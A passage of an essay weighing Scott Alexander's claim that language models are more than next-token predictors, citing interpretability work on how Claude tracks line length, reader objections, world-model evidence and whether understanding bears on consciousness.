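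Alexander's example is deciding where to break a line of text, which is literally next-token prediction. Researchers at Anthropic found that Claude represents the number of characters in the line so far as a position on a twisted curve in six dimensions. It can compare this number with the line's width by rotating such curves. Claude does more than look up how often a line break follows the previous word.

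This is a good reply to the word "only". Alexander admits that the comparison with brains is close rather than exact, and one reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten argued that it leaves out motives. People want to say something and check it before they say it, rather than merely predicting their next word. People can also act on the world and see what happens, whereas a network in pretraining can't affect the text it is trained on. Neither difference shows that the network fails to understand that text, but both could affect what it learns.

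The argument also supports less than Alexander seems to want. Every trained predictor differs from the process that trained it, even a simple program that counts which words follow which, so this difference can't show which predictors contain a world model. Alexander says that an AI's thoughts probably look like a world model, as ours do, but that needs its own evidence, and Vafa and colleagues' taxi networks are a reason not to assume it. Another commenter read the post as making a more modest claim, that calling a system "just a next-token predictor" doesn't settle whether it is intelligent or has a world model.

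The same commenter said that good prediction doesn't settle whether a system is conscious either. Understanding, in any of the senses above, doesn't settle this question either. Goldstein and Levinstein treat consciousness as a separate condition that a system may have to meet before it can be harmed. They mention a theory on which experiences of color depend partly on representing how colors resemble each other, and text-trained models may do some of that. But this is only one condition in one theory, and a model could meet it without experiencing anything.
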